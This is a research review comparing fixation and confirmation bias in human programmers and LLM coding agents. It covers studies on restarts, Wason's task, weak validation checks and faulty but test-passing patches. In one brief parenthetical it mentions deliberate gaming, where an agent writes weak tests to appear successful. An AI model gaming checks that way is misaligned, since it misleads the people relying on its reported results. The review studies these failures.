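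On harder problems, Li and colleagues compared five linked attempts, in which the model saw feedback on its earlier tries, with five separate attempts that each began from the original broken program. Four of the seven models did better with linked attempts, two did better starting over, and one barely changed. Starting over raised GPT-5.4's score from 29.1% to 34.7% but lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's from 23.0% to 13.1%. Although 84% of Qwen3.6-Plus's failures ended with a repeated error, fixation probably didn't cause most of them, because starting over should then have helped.

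The comparison was not quite fair, because Li and colleagues also used a higher randomness setting for the separate attempts. In another test, they changed only how much history the model saw. Older attempts can evidently hurt results as well as help them, since four of six models solved more problems with one previous round than with four. Gemma 4, for instance, solved 27.7% with one round and 21.6% with four.

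The most informative experiment is by Shen and colleagues, who worked with full agent runs. They chose 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent, based on the model Qwen3.6-27B, had solved in two to six of its eight tries. They then rebuilt the exact state of each run at many points and let the agent continue from there, again and again. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates

V(hₜ) = the probability of success, given the history up to step t and the steps that remain.

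They compared this with R, the probability that a fresh run would succeed in the same number of remaining steps. A restart is worthwhile when R is clearly higher than V.

In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. All 47 runs reached a point after which Shen and colleagues could put the chance of success below 15%, although the same agent solved the same tasks in a quarter to three quarters of fresh runs.

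Shen and colleagues then actually restarted the agent 240 times, from 30 of the runs. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The true gap may be smaller, because they picked moments when their estimates favoured restarting, and some of those estimates will, by chance, have understated how often continuing succeeds.

A restart also removes any bad code the agent has written, so the benefit might not come from clearing a wrong idea. But in 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, when there was little or no bad code to remove. This suggests that much of the drop came from what the agent had read and concluded. Shen and colleagues read four runs closely and found that the decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. But four runs is a small sample, and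 in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success declined over many steps, with no single step responsible for most of the loss.

Restarts have to come at the right time. Shen and colleagues calculate that restarting at the best moment would raise success on these tasks from 44% to 57%, provided that no run that was about to succeed was restarted. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower success by seven percentage points because it would discard good runs. Using another language model to find the agent's first mistake and restarting there would also lower success by three to eight points. The judging models often flagged mistakes in successful runs.

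A clean context does not help when the task is beyond the agent. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports an experiment, with 20 attempts per condition, in which a fresh context changed how the agent failed but did not make it succeed more often. At least 38 of the 40 runs failed, so the task may have been too hard for a restart to help. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, chose tasks that their agent could sometimes solve.

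Clearing the history can also remove useful evidence. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an argument from practitioners for keeping failed actions in the context so that the model stops repeating them. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) proposes a compromise: the agent restarts without the old messages but can choose to reuse the old code changes, which are marked as unverified. This keeps useful work while dropping the reasoning that may have misled the agent.

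### Breaks and second opinions

The developers whom Chattopadhyay and colleagues interviewed suggested getting unstuck by pair programming, comparing several solutions, setting a time limit, or looking for evidence against one's own hypothesis. One wanted an editor that would detect when a programmer had made five changes and got the same error each time, and would suggest trying something else. Li and colleagues' rule for stopping after three identical errors is nearly the same idea applied to models. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test whether any of the developers' suggestions reduces fixation.

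A clean restart is a more drastic remedy than a break because it leaves the agent with no record of its first diagnosis. A programmer who goes for a walk still remembers hers and may go straight back to it. Restarting an agent is more like giving the bug report to a colleague who hasn't heard the theory, except that the restarted agent uses the same model and may make the same wrong guess again. A colleague brings different knowledge and habits, so handing the task to a different model would be a closer equivalent.

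A comparable human experiment would take bugs that programmers were stuck on and give them to colleagues. Half of the colleagues would first hear the failed diagnosis, and the other half would see only the original report. If hearing the diagnosis made colleagues less likely to fix the bug, as an agent's history seems to do for the agent, that would be evidence that fixation in people and agents responds to the same conditions.

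### How close the likeness is

Fixation takes the same form in agents as in human programmers. P4 kept changing his query although the missing highlighting showed that something else was wrong, and the agent on Terminal-Bench kept working around a supposed permission problem although its own results contradicted that diagnosis. The human parallel is weaker for agents that resubmit identical programs. One developer in the field study typed the same keyword repeatedly, but that differs considerably from resubmitting a whole program unchanged after a message that it had failed.

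The evidence on when fixation occurs is still too incomplete to class it as either humanlike or novel. Both programmers and agents debug through small changes and quick checks, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw more fixation in that kind of work. Clean restarts help some agents on some tasks, but there is no equivalent measurement for people. None of these studies gave programmers and agents the same misleading clue.

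It is harder still to establish that agents and programmers fixate for the same reason. Shen and colleagues found that the same model often does better when restarted without the history of its run, which suggests that the history causes part of the agent's difficulty. Researchers can't run the same test on a programmer, because they can't erase her memory of her first diagnosis. Even for agents, the restarts don't show how the model's processing of the history produces the next wrong edit.

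## Confirmation bias in testing and debugging

Someone who fixates on a wrong diagnosis keeps it despite having seen evidence against it. A strong confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence that fits one's beliefs, can prevent someone from ever finding that evidence, because they run only the checks they expect to pass. Suppose the agent working on the calendar library edits the leap-year condition and then checks that the library accepts 29 February 2024. The check passes, but it would have passed before the edit too, so it doesn't show whether the bug is gone.

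Confirmation bias can affect both which evidence people look for and how they interpret it. A programmer who suspects the date-reading code might inspect only that code, or might see a test fail and blame the test. Unit tests check small pieces of code separately. Mohanani and colleagues link the bias to developers' common habit of writing these tests to confirm that the code works when they should be trying to make it fail.

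### Positive tests and severe tests

A check that someone expects to pass can still be a good one. In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha described a positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis on cases that should fit it. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), people apply this strategy to a hypothesis they are still testing, whereas confirmation bias concerns an established one.

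Positive tests can refute a hypothesis when the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis. Suppose a programmer believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, and checks 2024, 2028 and 2100 in an almanac. All three are divisible by four, but 2100 is not a leap year, so that positive test refutes her belief. Negative tests, such as 2023 or 2025, could not have refuted it, because years not divisible by four are never leap years. If the true rule is broader than the hypothesis, only a negative test can expose the mistake.

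Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, describe a more direct measure of a test's value, which they take from the psychologist Poletiek. It is called severity:

severity = P(result | hypothesis) / P(result)

The numerator is the probability of a supporting result if the hypothesis is true, and the denominator is its probability on background knowledge alone. Suppose the agent's edit to the leap-year condition has an even chance of being right. The library will accept 29 February 2024 either way, so that check has a severity of 1 and provides no evidence for the fix. It will reject 29 February 2100 only if the edit is right, so that result has a probability of 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 overall, which gives a severity of 2. The agent would expect both checks to pass, but only the second could have shown that the edit was wrong.

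### Wason's number task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic demonstration of confirmation bias, an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted, and they wrote down why they had chosen it. They could announce a rule at any time and carry on if it was wrong, for up to 45 minutes.

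In Wason's 2-4-6 task, people tried to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and being told whether each set fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most people first guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. If they then tried 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, they got a yes each time and grew more confident in a wrong answer. Trying 1-2-3, which breaks the guessed rule, would also have got a yes and shown that the guess was wrong.

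Wason measured how often people did this by dividing the number of tests that contradicted their current hypothesis (incompatible tests) by the number that fitted it (compatible tests). The ratio was 1.79 for the six people whose first announced rule was correct. For the other 23 it was 0.24, or about one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. Among those 23, the ratio was 0.50 for people who got the rule right at their second announcement and 0.19 for the rest. In the end, 21 of the 29 people found the rule.

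Wason's choice of rule makes positive testing look worse than it usually is, because the rule was broader than most people's guesses. The experiment shows that people keep using positive tests where such tests can't reveal a wrong guess, but not that they are avoiding evidence against their guesses. They may not have thought of a broader rule, in which case they had no reason to try 1-2-3.

### Testers who check what the specification describes

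In software testing, the specification of what a program should do tends to serve as the hypothesis. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments with people of varying expertise and found that they mostly tested only the functions in the specification. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found the same tendency in every condition they tried. Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced it somewhat, while errors in the program sometimes increased it.

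*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment from Oulu, Finland, with three replications. It compared tests of behaviour that the specification states with tests of behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. For the calendar library, a test of the first kind might check that the library rejects 31 April, as its documentation says it will. A test of the second kind might check what the library does with an empty date, which the documentation doesn't mention.

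In the original experiment, 42 master's students designed tests for a music application. All of them covered a larger share of the specified behaviours than of the unspecified ones, although their lecturers had encouraged them to think of unspecified behaviours. They also wrote more tests for specified behaviours (r = 0.60, where 0.5 is conventionally a large effect). Students who had 30 minutes showed no more bias than those who had 60. Across all four experiments, however, Salman and colleagues found that time pressure significantly increased the bias.

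These counts show that testers rarely test behaviour the specification doesn't cover, which matters because most specifications are incomplete. They don't show that testers avoid severe tests. Faulty code may well fail a test of specified behaviour, so such a test can be severe, and if the specification were complete there would be nothing else to test.

Researchers disagree about whether experience reduces confirmation bias. Both 1994 studies found that expertise partly reduced it. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed twelve testers for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* and also linked experience to tests that try to break the software. But Calikli and Bener found almost no effect when they gave Wason's puzzles to 36 employees of a telecommunications company and 28 graduate students. The more experienced employees averaged 1.11 on Wason's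 ratio and the less experienced 1.12. Among the students, experience made a significant difference only to scores on puzzles set in software development.

Both findings could be right, because experience may teach testers which inputs tend to break programs without changing how they approach a puzzle about numbers. In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, Calikli and Bener (2015) studied 174 people and found low bias among those with good logical reasoning and hypothesis-testing skills. They also cite Teasley and colleagues' finding that testers are four times as likely to choose a positive test as a negative one.

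How much harm the bias does is less certain. In the 2010 study, measures of developers' bias explained about 42% of the variation in how many of their files contained defects. Calikli and Bener calculated this from 124 groups of developers, but the groups overlapped and all came from one project team of 28 people, so the real sample was much smaller. The testers who reported more bugs than average did worse on Wason's number task and also let more defects through to customers. Calikli and Bener suggest that these testers may have been assigned the worst code.

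### Language models on Wason's task

Salman, Waseem and colleagues report preliminary evidence in *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* that ChatGPT-4.0 tests in the same way, favouring specified behaviour when it designs tests. Jhaveri and colleagues ran Wason's own task on a larger scale. They gave models a set of three numbers that fitted several plausible rules, including the hidden one. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a new set, and learned whether that set fitted the hidden rule. To compute Wason's ratio, they had another model translate each guess into a short program that checked whether the proposed set fitted the guess.

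Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models but count them as eleven, because they list three Qwen3 models both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model generates reasoning before it answers. The oldest, GPT-4o, came out in 2024 and the newest in 2025, so all of them are old by late-2026 standards. Every model proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones, and the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. The highest rate the researchers report, 78%, came only after they added instructions designed for people.

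One of these instructions, called Think-in-Opposites, is to pick a feature of the example, imagine a set of numbers with the opposite feature, and test that set. The table shows the instruction's effect on the six models in thinking mode.

| Model | Games solved | Ratio | Games solved with Think-in-Opposites | Ratio with Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
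| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

The other instruction, Dual-Goal, tells the model to find two rules at once, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't. Averaged over both instructions, the six thinking models improved from 42% to 56%. The five models without thinking benefited much less, solving an average of 19% of games with the plain instructions, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal.

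Psychologists devised both instructions for people, so this is some evidence that human and machine errors occur under the same conditions as well as taking the same form, at least for thinking models solving number puzzles. But bias can't fully explain failure. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, the model solved more games (41%, up from 33%) even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

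The ratio also counts some good tests as biased. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument but keep Wason's measure because most of their own hidden rules are broad. Some are narrow, such as "all end with 1". If a model guesses "all odd" and proposes 3-5-7, the answer is no, which refutes the guess, but the measure still records the test as compatible.

In a further experiment, closer to debugging, Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own tests from games played with Think-in-Opposites, then gave it hard mathematics problems and up to five more attempts at each one it got wrong. The fine-tuned model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original model. A larger model improved from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance. The training contained no mathematics problems, so the smaller model seems to have learned something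 general about giving up a wrong answer.

### What an agent's passing check proves

Xu and Wu (2026) studied agents fixing real code, which none of these puzzles involves. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, they measured what agents' own checks prove about the bugs the agents are supposed to fix. In their example, an agent has to repair a date-formatting function with a bug in its locale handling, the part that adapts dates to a user's language and region. The agent edits the function and writes a test that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because the function already returned a string.

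To detect such cases automatically, Xu and Wu recorded every check that an agent ran after its first edit to the program. They separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program, because a test might otherwise fail on the original code for a trivial reason, such as a missing function that the agent added later. They then ran each check on the original buggy code, the agent's code at that moment, and the code with the developer's fix.

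Running the check on the original code shows whether it could have detected the bug. Running it on the developer's fix shows whether a correct solution would pass. In the date example, the string test passes on all three versions. A test that requests a date in French and expects "3 mars 2026" fails on the buggy code and passes on both fixes. If the test also requires spacing that only the agent's patch produces, it fails on the developer's fix. A test that expects an English month name for a French user passes on the buggy code and fails on the developer's fix, so passing it suggests that a patch is wrong.

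The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks from 64 projects. Half of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from a newer collection of problem reports filed after the model's training data ended. In 643 runs, the agent made 3,730 checks. Of these, 2,548 passed on the agent's code and gave usable results on the other two versions:

| On the buggy code | On the developer's fix | What a pass on the agent's patch shows | Checks | Share |
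|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch corrects something that the developer's fix also corrects | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | The patch changes the behaviour, but the check would reject the developer's fix | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | The patch has not broken what the check covers | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | The patch behaves in a way that the developer's fix does not | 30 | 1.2% |

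The checks in the last two rows, 46.0% of the total, could not distinguish the patch from the original bug. As evidence of a fix, they have a severity of 1 or less. Many were still worth running. A careful programmer also reruns a project's existing tests after a change to check that nothing else broke, and most of those tests will have passed before the change.

When Xu and Wu let the agent work as usual, it submitted a patch in 23.8% of runs after passing only checks that could not have detected the bug. In another 72.9% of runs, it ran at least one check that could have. The 23.8% may slightly overstate how often the agent tested poorly, because Xu and Wu did not count checks it ran before its first edit, when it might have been reproducing the bug.

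Weak evidence doesn't make a patch wrong, but it does go with failure. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which patches would pass the benchmark's official tests. Without information about the agent's checks, it ranked a successful run above a failed one 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance. With that information, it did so 69% of the time. (Passing the official tests is not proof of correctness either, since a plausible patch can pass them and still be wrong.)

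### Feedback on weak checks

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents would do better if they knew which of their checks were weak. They ran every task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent worked as usual. In the second, it received a reminder after each new passing check to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported problem. In the third, it received a similar message along with the result of running that check on the original buggy code.

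The agent submitted on weak evidence alone in 23.8% of the ordinary runs, 21.4% of the runs with reminders and 13.6% of the runs with results from the buggy code. The gap of 7.8 percentage points between the last two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9), but it is smaller than the 10 points that Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest. They attribute about a third of the total improvement to the reminder, though that part is less certain because the difference between the reminder and no message could be due to chance.

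The feedback did not measurably increase the share of successful patches, which was 66.0% with the reminder and 66.8% with the results. It removed weak evidence from about 8% of runs. If those runs failed at the average rate of about one in three, fixing every failure among them would have raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size, so better checks may still be useful.

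Xu and Wu repeated the experiment on 20 of the tasks with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Without messages, Terra submitted on weak evidence in 40.5% of runs, compared with 18.9% for Sol on the same tasks. The reminder alone reduced Terra's rate by 7.5 percentage points, and adding results from the buggy code produced no detectable further reduction.

They also ran Sol on these tasks with a different scaffold, the program that controls how the agent works. This scaffold required the agent to submit a plan first and to complete a verification phase before submitting its patch. Weak submissions fell to 8.3% even without messages. This is promising, but 8.3% is only three of 36 runs, and the scaffold changed planning as well as testing.

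Something similar seems to hold for people. Mohanani and colleagues report that warning people about a bias, or even giving them personal feedback on it, rarely works, and that extended training is expensive. As an alternative, they describe redesigning the task. A scaffold with a compulsory verification phase does this, whereas a reminder is closer to a warning. Terra's response to the reminder suggests that warnings may work better on some agents than on people, though the estimate is rough because there were so few runs.

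### Tests written after the code

An agent can also weaken its tests by reading the code before writing them. If it first reads the calendar library's faulty condition, it may infer the intended behaviour from that code and write a test that expects the library to accept 29 February 2100. That test passes on the faulty code and will fail when someone corrects the code.

Xu and Wu summarise two 2026 studies of this problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis found that tests a model generated after seeing an incorrect implementation detected fewer faults than tests generated independently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a controlled study. The mechanism resembles what Leventhal and colleagues saw when they had human testers think aloud. Those testers took their hypotheses from the specification, and the faulty code serves as the model's specification.

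In Xu and Wu's data, only 30 of the 2,548 passing checks accepted the buggy code and rejected the developer's fix. That may be because their agents started from a bug report, which identified the existing behaviour as wrong. An agent that writes a new feature and then its tests has no such report, so its tests are probably more likely to accept buggy code. Xu and Wu also cite Hora and Robbes, who found that agents' code changes make heavier use of mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of a program. A test that replaces too much of the program with mocks may pass without running the code it is meant to check.

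The usual remedy for human programmers is test-driven development, in which they write the tests before the code. Calikli and Bener expected developers who work this way to show less confirmation bias, because the method encourages them to be critical of their own code. They compared development methods and found no such effect. But they measured bias mainly with Wason's puzzles about numbers and cards, and writing tests first could produce better tests without changing how developers reason about those puzzles.

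### Bias, economy or no stopping rule

An agent that submits a patch on weak evidence may be favouring checks that its patch will pass, which would be confirmation bias. It may instead be saving effort, since a test that the output is a string is easier to write than one that reproduces a locale bug. Or it may have no rule for deciding when it has tested enough, so that it sometimes stops before it has run a useful check. (Deliberate gaming, where an agent writes a weak test in order to appear successful, is a separate problem.)

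Xu and Wu's results fit fairly well with the explanation that the agent lacks a stopping rule. Of the ordinary runs that ended in a patch, 48.1% contained both useful and useless passing checks, which is hard to explain if the agent avoids checks that might fail. Runs with the compulsory verification phase, a crude stopping rule, had far fewer weak submissions. Sol also improved when it was given the results of its checks on the buggy code, so part of its problem seems to have been that it lacked information about which checks were weak.

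Saving effort could still be part of the explanation, because training may have taught the model to finish quickly whatever its limits. The agents had room to check more, since they used on average about 30 of the 200 model responses available, and rerunning the checks on the buggy code took a median of 11 seconds per run. The human evidence is similarly ambiguous. If testers under time pressure write more tests of specified behaviour, as Salman and colleagues found, some of what researchers call confirmation bias may be a sensible way to use limited time.

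An agent whose stopping rule depends on evidence should be more likely to submit after a check that could have detected the bug than after one that couldn't. If it submits equally often after both, it has no such rule. Xu and Wu have published data on each check, so other researchers may be able to do a first test of this prediction without running new agents.

It would take an experiment to distinguish bias from saving effort. Researchers could ask an agent to check either its own patch or an identical patch presented as someone else's. In half of each group, they could supply a script that reproduces the bug, so that a severe test takes little effort. If the agent is biased towards its own work, it should test the patch presented as someone else's more severely, with or without the script. If it is saving effort, the script should lead to more severe tests and the supposed author should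 make no difference. The same design would work with programmers, whose tests could be replayed on the three versions of the code in the same way.

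## Fixes that fail or create new bugs

A fix can pass every test its author runs and still be wrong. Suppose the agent working on the calendar library changes the leap-year condition so that century years are never leap years. The project's tests pass, and the library now correctly rejects 29 February 2100. But it also rejects 29 February 2000, a real date that it accepted before the change.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) counts a patch as correct only if it introduces no new errors and no other test could fail because of the original bug. A faulty fix leaves the bug partly in place or introduces a new one. The agent's patch is therefore both plausible and faulty. Adding a test for the year 2000 would make it implausible without changing the code.

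### How often programmers' fixes are wrong

Böhme and colleagues gave eleven professional programmers and one researcher 27 real bugs from find and grep, two widely used command-line programs. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code and a failing test, and had to write a patch that made the test pass. Of their 290 patches, 282 (97%) did. Two researchers then reviewed the code, calling a patch wrong only if they could explain why, and judged 182 patches correct, which is 63% of all patches and about 65% of those that passed the test.

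Of the 108 wrong patches, 60 caused a regression, meaning they broke something that had worked before. Another 22 were incomplete, and 19 treated only the symptom, for instance by deleting a check so that it could no longer fail. The remaining seven changed something the programmer should have left alone, such as a third-party library. One bug made `find` return files exactly two days old when the user asked for newer ones. Searches for older files had the same problem, which was described in the bug report, but one participant's patch fixed only the searches for newer files.

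Misdiagnosis can explain only some of these failures. On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same diagnosis for each bug. Since 37% of the patches were wrong, many of the incorrect ones must have come from people who had understood the problem.

The participants were new to the code and had about 45 minutes for each bug, so the people who maintain a program might do better. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and had affected users. The share rose to 39% for concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These are minimum rates because they leave out faulty fixes that nobody has noticed.

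Yin and colleagues put much of the blame on developers and reviewers who didn't know the code well enough. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. On its own, this figure doesn't show that these developers make worse fixes, since they may have made a similar share of the correct ones.

### Agent patches that pass the tests

Agents also produce many patches that are plausible but wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 studies of how researchers judge patches, including several on coding agents. In one, three systems wrote 877 patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 68 of them (7.8%) failed when researchers ran all the tests the projects' developers had written.

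The same researchers also compared how each patch and the developer's fix behaved on newly generated inputs. They found differences in 260 patches and inspected 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Often the bug report doesn't specify what the program should do with an unusual input, and the developer's fix may handle it in a particular way only by accident.

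A larger project, SWE-ABS, wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. Some of the failed patches may be valid, because tests can be too strict. Before the main run, the SWE-ABS researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that required details specific to the developer's own code, and they corrected or removed those tests. The original tests can also be too strict, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, and other correct solutions may fail them. Such alternatives are common. In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, 18 of the 27 bugs had at least one correct fix that worked on a different principle from the original developer's.

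Even the stronger tests miss some faults. *More Effort or a Different Model* (2026) examined 30 agent patches for the web framework Django that had passed both the original and the SWE-ABS tests. Three were wrong: each failed on an input that the official fix handled and no test had tried. The true rate of faulty fixes among passing patches could therefore be above or below 20%.

Revising code until it passes a particular set of tests can produce a plausible but faulty patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks and could see a set of model-generated tests, but not the benchmark's own. Of the first patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 passed the visible tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After the model used the visible tests to revise its patches, 251 passed them, and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The number of patches passing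 the visible tests therefore rose by 22, but the number passing both sets rose by only eight. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and nine. Wu and colleagues report that in an earlier study of small programs, novice programmers' patches also fitted the tests provided better than the actual requirement.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on 404 bugs that required edits in several separate places. Claude Code did best, with patches that passed all available tests for 93% of the bugs, and Qwen Code did worst, at 27%. Success fell as the edits became more varied and more widely spread through the project. The weaker agents often introduced new test failures.

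Some of the passing patches may also have been incomplete. Nashid and colleagues recorded how often each agent edited every file that the developers had changed, and Codex had the highest rate, at 75.3%. Claude Code's rate was no higher than that, but it passed all the tests on 93% of the bugs, so on at least 17% of the bugs it passed without editing every file in the developers' fix. Some of these patches will be valid alternatives, but others may have left part of the bug in a file that the tests did not cover.

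### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, want more from a patch than passing tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 agent pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

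METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that 68% baseline, so an agent with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these patches were faulty because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

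METR also warns against treating this as a direct comparison between agents and people, because the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current agents. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 met maintainers' standards on only 13.4% of a harder set of tasks, the hardest in a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin.

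In a smaller study published in August 2025, METR found that a patch can work and still not be ready to merge. METR staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none that could be merged as is. Four had passed the human developers' tests. Only one of those four had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch ready.

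In working projects, rejection is even weaker evidence that a fix was wrong. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had closed 46.41% of 3,225 bug-fix pull requests from four agents without merging them. They read the discussions of 306 rejected requests. In 151 cases they could find no clear reason, in 53 the project had closed the request after a period of inactivity, and in 18 another pull request had replaced it. Developers had called the fix incorrect or incomplete in only 19 cases, and another 21 requests were rejected because builds or tests failed.

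### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Merged patches avoid some of these problems, because a project's later history shows which ones needed repair. The standard way to trace a bug to its origin is a method called SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors. It has four steps:

1. Search the project's history for commits that fix bugs, usually by looking for words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in their messages.
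2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed those lines.
4. Label that earlier commit as bug-inducing.

The SZZ algorithm tries to find the commit that introduced a bug by looking up the last change to the lines that the fix modified. When someone corrects a leap-year condition in a calendar library, for example, SZZ should find the commit that introduced the faulty condition. But if another developer has since renamed a variable on the same line, SZZ will identify the renaming commit instead. If the fix only adds lines, SZZ has no earlier change to look up. It also can only trace bugs that someone has noticed and fixed.

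These errors are frequent. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development*, used a version of SZZ from the software package PyDriller. They cite an evaluation in which only 39% of the commits this version labelled as bug-introducing had introduced a bug (precision), and it found 67% of the commits that had (recall).

Wrong labels tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose SZZ labels 100 pull requests in a human sample, 39 correctly and 61 incorrectly. If agents introduced 50% more bugs in a sample of the same size, and SZZ again labeled 61 incorrectly, it would label about 59 + 61 = 120 agent pull requests, so the true difference of 50% would look like 20%.

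### Three studies with conflicting results

Three studies from 2026 compare what happened to agents' and people's code after it entered a project, and they seem to disagree. *Who Finishes the Job* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for follow-up fixes to merged pull requests in popular projects. A later pull request counted as a candidate if it was a bug fix, edited at least one of the same files, and was merged within 30 days. A language model then judged which candidates repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. A human annotator checked a sample of the fixes the model had verified and found that the model was right about 90% of them.

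In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) took a census of agent activity across more than 180 million repositories. They identified agents' commits from account names and signatures in commit messages, then counted how many were later reverted. They also used a rough form of SZZ, checking for each human bug fix whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file.

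Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied SZZ to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones from popular Python projects. They divided the time that agents had been active in each project into four equal periods and matched the two groups by project and period.

| Study | Measure | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a candidate fix within 30 days | 20.9% and 14.7%; odds 1.41 times as high within the same projects |
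| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% and 2.34%; odds 1.62 times as high within the same projects |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, Claude Code | 1.1% and 1.6%; 32% lower |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, Aider | 0.17% and 0.90%; 82% lower |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, OpenHands | 1.38% and 1.03%; 34% higher |
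| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a bug-inducing commit | Lower in all four periods, but significantly so only in the last |

The odds of a fix are the probability that one follows divided by the probability that none does. Fixes are rare enough here that odds 1.62 times as high mean a probability about 1.6 times as high. This amounts to roughly one extra verified fix for every 75 merged pull requests. The estimated odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

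### What could reconcile them

The studies conflict partly because they cover different agents in different workflows. Most of the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed came from Codex, Devin and Copilot, and only 130 of 6,774 came from Claude Code. Claude Code dominates the census of commits, where Codex barely appears. Developers typically run Claude Code on their own machines and can throw away bad code before committing it, as users in the *SWE-chat* logs often did. Reverts therefore measure the quality of the code that developers kept after discarding a good deal of the agent's output.

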